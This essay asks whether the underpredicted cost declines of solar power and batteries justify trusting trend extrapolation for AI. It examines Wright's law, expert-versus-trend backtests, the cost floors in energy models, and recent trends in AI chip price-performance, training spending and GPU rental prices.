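# What underpredicted clean-energy cost declines imply for forecasting AI costs and capabilities

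## The clean-energy forecasting failure and the argument drawn from it for AI

Solar panels and batteries became cheap much sooner than most energy models had projected. For decades, the models behind climate policy predicted that their costs would fall slowly. Costs actually fell by roughly 10% a year, and extending the past trend would have given a more accurate forecast. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this that when experts expect a steady trend to level off, but the data show no sign of it, forecasters should trust the trend.

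*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examines 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that run integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together and inform the UN's climate panel. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and no projection reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

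Compounding makes that gap large. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, and about $54 at 6% a year. At the actual rate, it cost about $20.

The modellers defend their outputs as projections rather than forecasts, because each one describes what would happen if decision-makers pursued a given climate target in the best possible way. Way and colleagues accept the distinction and conclude that it would have been a bad idea to read the numbers even as conditional forecasts, which hold only if some other quantity, such as deployment, follows a stated path. But the numbers fed into judgements about what decarbonisation would cost, so the miss mattered even if the modellers didn't intend them as forecasts. The teams also reported in 2014, four years into the decade they were describing.

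Writers on AI more often cite a different chart. For years, the researcher Auke Hoekstra has plotted the solar projections of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes a yearly energy outlook. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the chart as showing that the IEA moves its starting point up each year to match the latest installations, then draws a nearly flat line from there. The pattern persists in an IEA scenario quoted by *The Uncertainty Principle* (2025), which holds yearly solar additions at about 540 gigawatts until 2035. Hoekstra's chart shows how many panels people install but not what they cost, and an argument about AI prices needs the cost record.

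### Two formulas for a falling cost

Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, ties cost to production. Unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles:

C(Q) = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, C₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production stood at Q₀, and b is an exponent that the forecaster estimates from past data. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve one starts. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate:

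learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b of about 0.32. A $100 product then costs $80 after one doubling of cumulative production, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. But each further 20% cut requires twice as much new output as the last, and ten doublings bring cumulative production to 1,024 times its original level. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates b at 0.38 for solar modules, a learning rate of 23%, compared with an average of about 20% in earlier studies.

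The generalised Moore's law drops production and uses only the calendar. Unit cost falls by a fixed percentage r each year:

C(t) = C₀ × (1 − r)^t

Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law often give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows by a constant fraction g each year, then Q / Q₀ equals (1 + g)^t, and Wright's law becomes the generalised Moore's law with 1 − r = (1 + g)^(−b). Solar power fits this pattern fairly well. Way and colleagues report that energy from solar grew by 44% a year over thirty years. If cumulative production grew at about that rate, a 20% learning rate implies that costs fell by about 11% a year, close to the long-run trend. Lafond and colleagues find similarly smooth growth for most of the 51 products and technologies in their data, which is why the two laws usually forecast about equally well.

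The generalised Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production changes pace. Costs fall on a fixed schedule under the generalised Moore's law, but under Wright's law they fall more slowly if deployment slows, so a Wright's law forecast is always conditional on deployment. A model that underestimates how many panels will be installed will therefore overestimate their cost, and the IEA's flat deployment forecasts and the 2.6% average forecast for cost declines may partly reflect the same mistake.

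Neither formula explains why costs fall. Way and colleagues treat cumulative production as an easily measured proxy for the real causes, such as research and general effort, and Lafond and colleagues note that causation may also run the other way, since cheaper products sell more. Forecasters still rely on Wright's law. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) uses a version with random shocks to project solar module costs. It leaves out Japan because protectionism pulled Japanese prices away from the global average after 2010.

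### Percent a year and times cheaper a year

Energy researchers usually state a cost trend as a percentage fall per year, while people who write about AI often state how many times cheaper something gets per year. A yearly fall of r makes a product 1 / (1 − r) times cheaper. A 15% fall makes it 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18, times cheaper, and an 80% fall makes it 1 / 0.2, or 5, times cheaper.

| Fall per year | Times cheaper per year | Time for cost to halve | $100 after ten years |
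|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average solar projection) | 1.03 | 26 years | $77 |
| 15% (actual solar, 2010–2020) | 1.18 | 4.3 years | $20 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 year | 10 cents |
| 80% | 5 | 5 months | a thousandth of a cent |

When costs fall quickly, large differences in speed can look small in percentage terms. An annual fall of 90% rather than 80% makes something 10 times cheaper each year instead of 5.

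Training is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Companies price inference by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word fragment.

Some AI costs have fallen at the rates listed at the bottom of the table. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by a factor of at least 200 in four years, which averages to a factor of about 3.8, or a fall of 73%, each year. By comparison, solar systems became 5 times cheaper in the decade after 2010.

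### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from clean energy to AI runs as follows.

1. On solar power and batteries, simple trends forecast costs better than experts and their models did.
2. The reasons for this are not peculiar to energy.
3. AI costs and capabilities follow trends of the same kind.
4. AI experts err in the way that energy experts did, by expecting progress to slow too soon.
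5. Reactions to the trend, from investors, companies and governments, will not bend it.

Therefore, where the trend and the experts disagree about AI, the trend should prevail.

The evidence is strongest for solar costs. Besides the 2,905 projections, Way and colleagues point to a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs that used plain Wright's law and came far closer than any model projection of the time. They find the same bias towards high costs in projections for wind and batteries, and they cite backtests (trials of a forecasting method on past data) across some 50 technologies. They also say that the same energy models did better on fossil fuels, so the finding applies to fast-improving technologies and not to energy forecasting in general.

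It is harder to say whether the causes generalise. Many of the failed models already contained Wright's law, and their builders then added a floor below which costs could never fall and a cap on how fast anyone could build. They did this because the models calculate the cheapest energy system, often assuming perfect foresight, and without limits the results would call for installing solar panels faster than any society could. But nobody knew where the limits belonged, every choice made the forecasts more pessimistic, and real costs repeatedly fell below the assumed floors. Optimising models that need such limits are fairly unusual, and most AI forecasts do not use them. However, forecasters in any field could make the more ordinary mistake of putting a ceiling on progress without evidence for where it is.

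The claim that AI follows trends of the same kind is a strong one, because few technologies do. Way and colleagues sort technologies into two groups. In the great majority, such as fossil fuels, costs after inflation have stayed roughly flat, and nuclear power has even become more expensive. Only a select group shows the steady exponential decline of solar panels or transistors. For most technologies, extrapolating the past trend would therefore predict roughly flat costs. Solar power's decline is no reason to presume that a new technology will get cheaper, and the case that AI belongs to the select group has to come from AI data.

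The solar record is also no evidence that AI experts err in the same direction as energy experts, who were too cautious. AI experts may be too bold, in which case following the advice to overrule them would make forecasts worse.

The premise about reactions is the easiest to overlook, because in solar's case the main reactions helped. Governments subsidised panels, production grew, and costs came down. Way and colleagues expect that staying on the recent growth path will take further policy support. A forecaster who extends an AI trend also assumes something about how people with money and power will react to it.

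### A claim about costs and a claim about capabilities

The conclusion can be about costs or capabilities, and people conflate the two. The claim about costs is that a given amount of computation, or a given quality of AI output, will keep getting cheaper at the past rate, which is faster than experts expect. The claim about capabilities is that the best AI systems will keep improving at the past rate and will reach some important level sooner than experts expect.

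The claim about AI costs is closer to the solar case, and some forecasters have applied Wright's law to AI directly. Downing (2022) did so in *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators* for ARK Invest, an investment firm that had a financial interest in the answer and had earlier applied the law to lithium-ion batteries. He estimated that the cost of a unit of AI computing, including the chip and its running costs, fell by 37.5% with each doubling of the units produced, or 48% a year from 2014. He projected that performance which cost $11,000 in 2014 would cost 5 cents in 2030.

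That figure depends heavily on how much computing the industry produces. His table puts the cost at $59 in 2022. If it kept falling at the same yearly rate for another eight years, it would reach about 30 cents. At his learning rate, reaching 5 cents takes about 15 more doublings of production, compared with about 11 in the previous eight years, so the forecast requires production to grow faster. Downing also measures production in units of computing, so a faster chip both raises the production figure and lowers the cost per unit. Some of the fit to Wright's law comes from this way of counting.

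Most explicit uses of the solar analogy concern capabilities. *Where AI predictions go wrong* (Piper, 2024) describes a dispute over whether bigger models would keep getting better. People who expected them to improve accused their critics of "playing the IEA game", repeatedly predicting a plateau while the trend kept rising. The critics replied that the same kind of extrapolation would predict that a baby who doubles its weight in its first months will eventually weigh trillions of pounds. Piper grants that the IEA would have done better with a straight line, but denies that this settles anything about AI. She argues that predicting solar required studying how panels are made and why that was getting cheaper. The evidence is against her on this last point. The 2010 forecast needed only past costs and production, and Way and colleagues stress that costs in the fast-improving group are predictable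 even when the particular inventions behind them are not.

Scott Alexander makes the comparison most directly, in his blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. Alexander lists three cases in which forecasters predicted the flattening too early: United Nations projections of birth rates, IEA forecasts of solar deployment, and a Wharton team's 2026 attempt to fit a plateau to AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The next model released exceeded the Wharton team's curve.

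Three misses do not establish an error rate, because a list of misses leaves out forecasters who correctly predicted a plateau. Alexander himself gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that flattened. He also proposes something milder than "the trend prevails". He says the best method is to understand the process behind a trend, and suggests that someone who cannot do so assume it will last about as long again as it has so far. Under the distribution he picks, a trend that has run for 7 years continues for at least s more years with probability 7 / (7 + s). From 2026, that gives even odds of another seven years and a 22% chance of a break within two. A forecaster who accepted those odds would plan for both a continued trend and a break.

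*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion about experts without mentioning solar power. Schubert compares the growth of AI time horizons and AI revenue with a survey in which economists expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress. He gives the trends more weight, partly because he doubts that the respondents had thought much about the question. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting under the post, objects that a share's price over the last three years is not enough reason to buy it, and that extending any trend requires an explanation of what causes it. The share price is a good counterexample to trusting trends in general, but a weaker one against Wright's law, which has a long record of forecasts that researchers can check. The question for AI is whether its capability trends have a comparable record.

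AI progress is harder to extrapolate than energy costs because it is harder to measure. A unit of electricity was the same thing in 1990 and 2020, so its cost can be compared across those years. Schubert concedes that AI progress has no natural metric comparable to temperature in climate science, and in 2024 Piper thought the available measures of general reasoning were too poor to support a trend line. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation works best on tasks that AI systems can already do with some minimal competence, and is little help in forecasting tasks they cannot yet do. Since most of the future economic gains should come from the latter, a forecaster who only extends existing curves could badly underestimate what is coming, an error that critics of extrapolation do not expect.

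## What the energy record supports

The first premise of the argument from clean energy is that simple trends forecast the costs of solar power and batteries better than experts did. The 2,905 solar projections are imperfect evidence for this because they came from computer models, and a modeller who reports what a model produces under some climate policy doesn't necessarily expect that result. A fairer test would ask specialists for their own estimates, extend the cost trend from the same date, and compare both with the outcome.

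### Experts and trends on the same six technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The experts' forecasts came from elicitations, structured surveys that ask specialists to estimate a future quantity, usually with ranges. The trend forecasts came from four statistical models based on either Wright's law or the generalised Moore's law. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water. Batteries were not included. The team started the forecasts in various past years and scored them against 2019 costs. None looked more than ten years ahead.

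Each forecast included a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times in ten. The experts' ranges contained the 2019 cost much less often than the trend models' ranges did, so the experts were overconfident. The trend models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower.

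However, the trend models, like the experts, overestimated costs. For five of the six technologies, median forecasts of the 2019 cost were too high. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies, along with social and market forces, changed the structure of the whole energy sector during the forecast period. A trend fitted to earlier data could not include that change. On this record, someone who had predicted faster progress than the trend would have been more accurate than both the models and the experts.

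Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) compares actual wind costs with the forecasts experts gave in a 2015 survey. By 2019–20, costs had fallen below even the experts' low estimates, an outcome they had given only a 10% chance. But over roughly those five years the learning rate for onshore wind was 35–46%, two to four times its long-run value, so a forecaster who extended the long-run trend would also have underestimated the decline. Berkeley Lab suggests competitive auctions, bigger turbines and low interest rates as causes, but acknowledges that this is speculation. In a repeat survey in 2020, 140 experts expected future costs about half as high as the 2015 group had.

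Experts may be cautious partly because they fear ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that much. If he is right, surveys partly measure what experts feel able to say in front of their colleagues.

Six technologies are also a small sample, and several of them are related. Onshore and offshore wind share suppliers and designers, the two electrolysers are similar, and the same policies and interest rates affected several of the six at once. Laura Diaz Anadon, the study's senior author, warns that it covers one period and correlated technologies. The team also notes that some expert ranges contained the true cost, and it declines to conclude that trend models do better in all or even most cases.

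### Tests on many technologies

Larger tests measure how well the trends forecast costs without experts. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 products, from transistors to beer. For each product and every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
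|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | About as good |
| Generalised Moore's law | Time | Close behind, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped for poor forecasts |

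The Nordhaus formula combines Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, with the generalised Moore's law, which relates cost to time. Because it includes both, it fit past costs at least as well as either, but its forecasts were erratic. Production usually grows steadily over time, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of a cost decline is due to each, and estimates of the split can be badly wrong. The simpler rules forecast better partly because they had fewer parameters to estimate.

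Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between products as between formulas. The most forecastable products included beer, cane sugar, sodium and aluminium, so a good average score across the 62 products partly reflects slow-changing products that are easy to forecast.

Way and colleagues rely on a later version of Wright's law that also forecasts its own error. In the notation used above for Wright's law, it is:

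log C(t) − log C(t−1) = −b × [log Q(t) − log Q(t−1)] + u(t) + 0.19 × u(t−1)

The first term on the right is ordinary Wright's law applied to one year's growth in cumulative production. u(t) is a random shock, whose typical size the forecaster estimates from past volatility. The coefficient 0.19 is the share of last year's shock that carries over. Each forecast starts from the latest cost. A run of bad shocks can make costs rise, so the forecast includes some probability that the trend fails.

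Researchers ran roughly 6,000 backtests of this kind on 50 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted at every forecast horizon. Its ranges were therefore about as wide as they should have been, though the right range for a volatile technology can be very wide. Way and colleagues also tried the method on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which had a short and volatile history.

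These backtests gave Wright's law the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. The advantage turns out to be small. Lafond and colleagues expected it to make Wright's law more accurate than the generalised Moore's law, but found that the two methods' errors were highly correlated. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) also produced well-calibrated forecasts for 53 technologies by extrapolating past costs over time, without production data.

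Trend forecasts were well calibrated across 50 technologies, but nearly all the trend forecasts in the test by Meng and colleagues were too high. Both results are possible because misses above and below the trend can balance across many products and decades, while a single shock can push every forecast for one sector in one decade off in the same direction. Anyone forecasting one technology over the next ten years is exposed to such a shock, so the good average record offers less protection than it seems to.

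Most of these tests also come from one circle of researchers. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote the papers by Nagy et al., Lafond et al. and Way et al., as well as another with Lafond, and Rupert Way worked on the comparison with experts. They have made much of their data public, so others can check the results.

### How floors and limits biased the energy models

The energy models that projected solar costs so badly mostly contained Wright's law, but their builders added floor costs and limits on deployment. A floor distorts a projection long before costs reach it, because modellers commonly make costs approach the floor gradually. One simple way to do this is to apply Wright's law only to the part of the cost above the floor F:

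C(Q) = F + (C₀ − F) × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

Suppose a product costs $100, the learning rate is 20% and the modeller sets a floor of $50. After three doublings of cumulative production, plain Wright's law gives a cost of $51, which is still above the floor. The version with the floor gives $76.

In a model that chooses the cheapest energy system, the higher cost also means that fewer panels are built, so cumulative production doubles fewer times and the cost falls even less. A limit on deployment starts the same loop by directly reducing the number of panels built. Neither constraint can lower a projected cost, so mistakes in setting them can't cancel out when many models are averaged.

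Way and colleagues found no evidence for the cost floors. The literature rarely explains the values, and one of the few explanations is the modellers' "own expert judgement". Newer runs of the same models used lower floors, again with little explanation. In a database of more than 100 technologies, Way and colleagues see no obvious sign of the slowdown in learning that some modellers say occurs as a technology matures. They accept a floor for the fuel that a coal plant burns and for energy from crops, which compete with food for farmland.

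This history makes it fairer to blame experts for what the models produced, because the part that failed was someone's judgement about where progress would have to stop, not the formula derived from data.

### The defence that projections are not forecasts

The modellers' reply that they offered projections, not forecasts, is a good defence of the deployment figures. A scenario that assumes a carbon tax does not fail just because parliaments vote the tax down.

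Differences between assumed and actual policy are a weaker defence of the cost projections. When Way and colleagues compared past solar projections with actual costs, they used only projections that assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, which should have had the lowest costs. If actual policy was weaker than assumed, the models' learning rule implies that actual costs should have been higher than projected, but they were much lower.

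The modellers could fairly object to the comparison with Wright's law, though, because their models try to project both deployment and cost. Way and colleagues forecast only cost, for a deployment level they choose, and describe their approach as less ambitious. The comparison with surveyed experts avoids both problems, since those experts were asked what they thought would happen.

### Recent projections of solar and wind costs

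Energy modellers have had a decade to learn from underpredicting solar's cost decline. A 2025 review in *Applied Energy*, which the reviewers summarise in pv magazine's *The future arrived early*, covered 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios. Most of the studies put the cost of a large solar plant in 2050 at $160 to $630 per kilowatt, while the global average is already about $500. Batteries for storing electricity already cost less than most projections for 2030.

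The paper's conclusion that the future "arrived decades early" is true only of the most pessimistic solar projections. Costs would have to fall by about another two-thirds to reach the lowest projections. More usefully, the paper attributes the error to outdated and inconsistent assumptions, including some about learning rates. It adds that learning rates for solar power and batteries tend to stay fairly stable over time, while forecasters often assume too few doublings of production. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory cut the projection of 2050 solar costs in its widely used dataset by more than half between the 2015 and 2024 editions.

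*Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, from November 2026, finds that outdated data was another mundane cause. It compares trend forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models in the database behind the UN climate panel's latest full report. For solar, 85% of the scenarios have costs above the median trend forecast, even after allowing for how much solar capacity each scenario assumes. But many of them start from a cost that was already out of date, and correcting it removes most of the gap. Some scenarios also assume less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has today. The forecasters' old data is enough to explain these errors, without a theory about the limits of solar power.

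The same paper gives some reason to expect a cost floor for wind power. It splits the cost of a solar or wind farm into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the remaining costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data. If that continues, the total cost of wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. The paper forecasts $43 for wind in 2050 and about $8 for solar, or $12–15 if solar deployment slows as it takes over the market.

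The arithmetic applies to any product with one part that gets cheaper and one that doesn't. If half the cost of a $100 wind farm is turbines, which get 4% cheaper each year, and the other half stays fixed, the total falls by 2% in the first year, reaches about $68 after 25 years, and never goes below $50. A forecaster who looked only at the total would see a steady decline at first and might extend it too far. The paper suggests that turbines became cheaper partly by growing, which also made them harder to install, while solar panels stayed about the same size.

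Farmer co-wrote both this paper and the one that found no evidence for floors. The wind floor is based on a component whose measured cost has stayed flat for decades, whereas the old solar floors were based on modellers' judgement. The wind floor is also a forecast, and a cheaper way to install turbines would prove it wrong.

### Was solar picked with hindsight?

People cite solar because it is where forecasters were most wrong. Most technologies have not had cost declines like solar's. Companies have captured carbon dioxide commercially for 50 years, mainly to push more oil out of the ground, and the cost has not come down. Oil, coal and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago after inflation, because better extraction methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits.

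Carbon capture is a serious objection to the idea that new technologies get cheaper faster than experts expect, but a weaker one to the rule that forecasters should extend the measured trend. Its measured cost trend was flat, so the rule would have forecast a flat cost.

A forecaster could also have recognized in advance that solar was improving quickly, since its costs had been falling since its first commercial use in 1958. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error band of 3 to 12 cents. Solar prices had risen shortly before, but industry experts expected the rise to be brief, which was consistent with the trend and proved correct.

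The large backtests have another selection effect. Nagy and colleagues included a product only if it had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production records in a unit that kept its meaning, so products that failed early or changed too much to compare are missing. This may be why nearly everything in their data improves exponentially, while Way and colleagues describe most technologies' costs as flat. The backtests show how trends behave in products that lasted, but someone forecasting a young technology doesn't yet know whether it will last.

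Experts may be more useful for describing young technologies than for predicting their prices. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and others (2024), who ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. They then look up the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar plants that concentrate sunlight with mirrors, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs, although three technologies are too few to show how well the method works in general.

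### Forecasts that depend on deployment

A Wright's law forecast is conditional on deployment, so it doesn't predict whether the world will build the panels. Way and colleagues stress this about their own scenario of a rapid energy transition, which they call plausible but neither inevitable nor necessarily likely.

The forecast also assumes that production causes the fall in cost. If some of the fall would have happened anyway, at a continuous annual rate a, while production grows at a continuous annual rate d for unrelated reasons, a forecaster who fits Wright's law will measure an exponent of b + a/d instead of the true b. For example, if costs fall at a continuous rate of 10% a year while production grows at 30%, the measured exponent is 0.33, a learning rate of 21%. If half of that fall would have happened anyway, the true learning rate is 11%.

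The mistake is harmless while production keeps growing at the same pace. If growth drops to 15% a year, the fitted law predicts that costs will fall by 5% a year, when they would actually fall by 7.5%. If governments double their spending on panels to bring costs down, the extra spending will reduce costs by less than the law predicts.

Separating the two causes requires a period when production changed for reasons other than cost. Way and colleagues describe a study of American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered as many tanks and aircraft as it needed to win. Production rose enormously and then fell when the war ended. About half of the cost decline came from production and half from a general trend over time. So production lowers costs, but by less than a simple reading of an experience curve suggests.

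Forecasters must also decide what counts as one technology. They could treat a new wind turbine design as part of the old curve or as the start of a new one. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for electrolysers, several defensible ways of grouping designs, regions and cost components lead to materially different projections, even with the same learning rate.

### Unit costs and usefulness

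All of these tests forecast unit costs. Nagy and colleagues call unit cost a crude measure because a product's performance has many aspects and the unit itself can change. For example, a transistor on a modern chip and one that engineers once bought as a separate component each count as one unit, though they may behave quite differently.

Even solar power has this problem. The usual cost measure divides a plant's lifetime cost by the electricity it produces. Critics object that this counts a kilowatt-hour at noon the same as one in the evening, when people want it more. The solar forecast by Nagy and colleagues also leaves out storage. A correct forecast of panel prices would not have shown whether a country could run on solar power at night, because that depended on batteries, which had their own cost trend. The record contains no test of whether cost trends can predict when a technology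 becomes good enough for a new use.

### The lesson in its exact form

The energy record supports extending the cost trend for a product that has a stable unit, a long record of steadily falling cost, and production that keeps growing at about the same pace. For such a product, the trend is a better central forecast of unit cost than a survey of specialists or a model with an assumed floor. The evidence against surveyed specialists covers six related technologies over at most ten years, and the trend was usually too pessimistic in those cases as well. Forecasters who follow this rule should give a wide range around the trend and assume a floor only when someone can identify the part of the cost that has stopped falling.

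## The price of computing hardware

Of the inputs to AI, chips are the most like solar panels. Factories mass-produce standard designs, the chips are sold at a price per unit, and manufacturers state how much computation each one performs per second. If AI costs follow the same kind of trend as solar costs, the trend should be easiest to see in chips.

The research group Epoch AI tracks the price-performance of AI chips, the amount of computation a dollar buys. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total performance of the chips companies bought by what they paid, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Computing performance therefore became 1.49 times cheaper each year, a 33% fall in price, while solar systems became 1.18 times cheaper each year in the 2010s.

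Three years is a short period for measuring a trend, but a nine-year comparison gives much the same rate. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, launched its P100 in 2016. Its GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much and performs roughly 200 times as much computation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computation, an increase that also averages 49% a year.

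Older estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier Epoch AI figure of about 1.3 times a year to work out how much hardware has contributed to cheaper AI. Even at that rate, chips have become cheaper more quickly than solar power systems did.

Price-performance also improves much less smoothly than an annual average suggests. From 2023 to mid-2024 it grew by only 6% a year, and a forecaster looking at those eighteen months could have concluded that progress was ending. It then grew by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The price of the older H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Most of the gain came from buyers switching to a new product, so a forecast for the next twelve months depends heavily on when the next product ships.

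Epoch AI's measure uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Actual speed depends on software, memory and the connections between chips, so the cost of a particular job may fall faster or slower than the trend.

### Four meanings of hardware cost

A claim that AI hardware is getting cheaper or more expensive can refer to any of four quantities, which have recently moved in different directions.

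| Quantity | Who pays it | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making a chip | The chip's designer | Memory rose from 52% to 63% of component costs |
| Sale price per unit of performance | Companies that buy chips | Fell by about 33% a year, 2023–2025 |
| Hourly rental price | Companies that rent chips | Rose by 38% for an H100, October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Total bill for a training run | AI developers | Grows about 3.5 times a year |

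The cost of making a chip is closest to what Wright's law describes, but outsiders usually see only sale prices, which include the seller's profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay, so some of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin. If competition shrank that margin, the measured trend in performance per dollar would speed up without any technical progress, but only until the margin was gone.

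Component costs can also slow the fall in a product's price. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a growing share of chip costs goes to memory. Memory may be getting cheaper more slowly than the rest of the chip, which would eventually slow the decline in chip prices, much as installation costs do for wind farms. It is equally possible that designers are putting more memory on each chip.

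The bill for a training run depends on how much computation the developer uses as well as on its price:

growth in the bill = growth in computation used ÷ growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Dividing by 1.49, the annual growth in computation per dollar, implies that spending grows about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports. If those reported rates held for four years, a developer would use 625 times as much computation and pay 150 times as much for it, with each unit costing about a quarter as much.

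Companies spent about $4 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's data in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, even though performance per dollar rose to 2.5 times its earlier level. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending also covers research and serving customers, so it is not the cost of a single model.

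### An early forecast of training costs

Forecasts of AI training costs can differ by years depending on whether they extend the past trend or rely on judgement. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US economic output in 2021. Across 124 AI systems, costs had grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year, and extending that trend gave 2032. The paper's best guess was 2040, which assumed growth by a factor of only about 1.6 a year from 2025, partly on an intuition that spending would slow.

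The plain trend looks better so far than the one adjusted for a slowdown. Epoch AI's current figure of 3.5 times a year covers some years that the 2023 forecaster had already seen, so it isn't a fully independent test, but Anthropic's total computing bill has also been growing about 4 times a year. The slowdown adjustment was set by judgement, as were the limits that energy modellers put on solar power.

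There is better reason, though, to expect a limit on spending growth than on the decline in computing prices. Spending that more than triples each year soon becomes a large share of the economy, while the cost of a unit of computation can keep falling for decades without exhausting anyone's budget. The slowdown predicted in the 2023 forecast may still happen, but at a different time.

How much a training run costs also depends on the accounting. Developers use their chips for many jobs, so the estimate charges each run for part of the chips' useful life:

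hardware cost = (training time ÷ useful life) × number of chips × price per chip

Suppose a developer trains a model for three months on 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. The hardware cost of the run is $37.5 million if the chips last two years, as the 2023 estimate assumed, and $12.5 million if they last six. A chip's useful life depends on how long someone will pay to use it, and until late 2025 most people in the market expected old chips to lose their value quickly.

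### The rental market turns

Many companies rent chips by the hour from cloud providers instead of buying them. In 2023, H100 chips were scarce and rented for $8 an hour. By October 2024, several resale markets offered them for under $2, according to *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024). Prices for one-year contracts fell more gradually. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* implies a typical price of about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.70 in October 2025, a fall of roughly 21% a year.

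Rental prices for H100 chips had been falling, and most people in the market expected them to fall a good deal further because Blackwell chips, which did much more computation per dollar, were arriving in volume. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies that spread the cost of their chips over six years.

Instead, the one-year price rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If the earlier decline had continued, the price would have been about $1.54, so the trend forecast was a third too low after only five months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for its index. It also arranges some rentals and sells its data to investors, so it has an interest in a busy market. But other price series from later in 2026 also show H100s renting well above the old trend.

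Demand rose first. Late in 2025, companies began making more use of AI models that anyone can download, which they could run on rented chips. Agents then added to demand. These are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps and often run in groups, and they used far more computation than chatbots did. SemiAnalysis also cites image and video generation as a cause of the rise.

Supply tightened at the same time. Contract prices for two common types of computer memory were on course to reach four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new installations. By March it was nearly impossible to find spare H100s or newer chips on any terms, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI developers renewed their contracts for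 old chips, which kept those chips off the market.

A forecaster who followed only posted prices would have missed much of the shortage. Providers usually keep their on-demand price, the rate for renting without a contract, fixed for long periods. When demand jumps, the chips sell out but the posted price stays the same.

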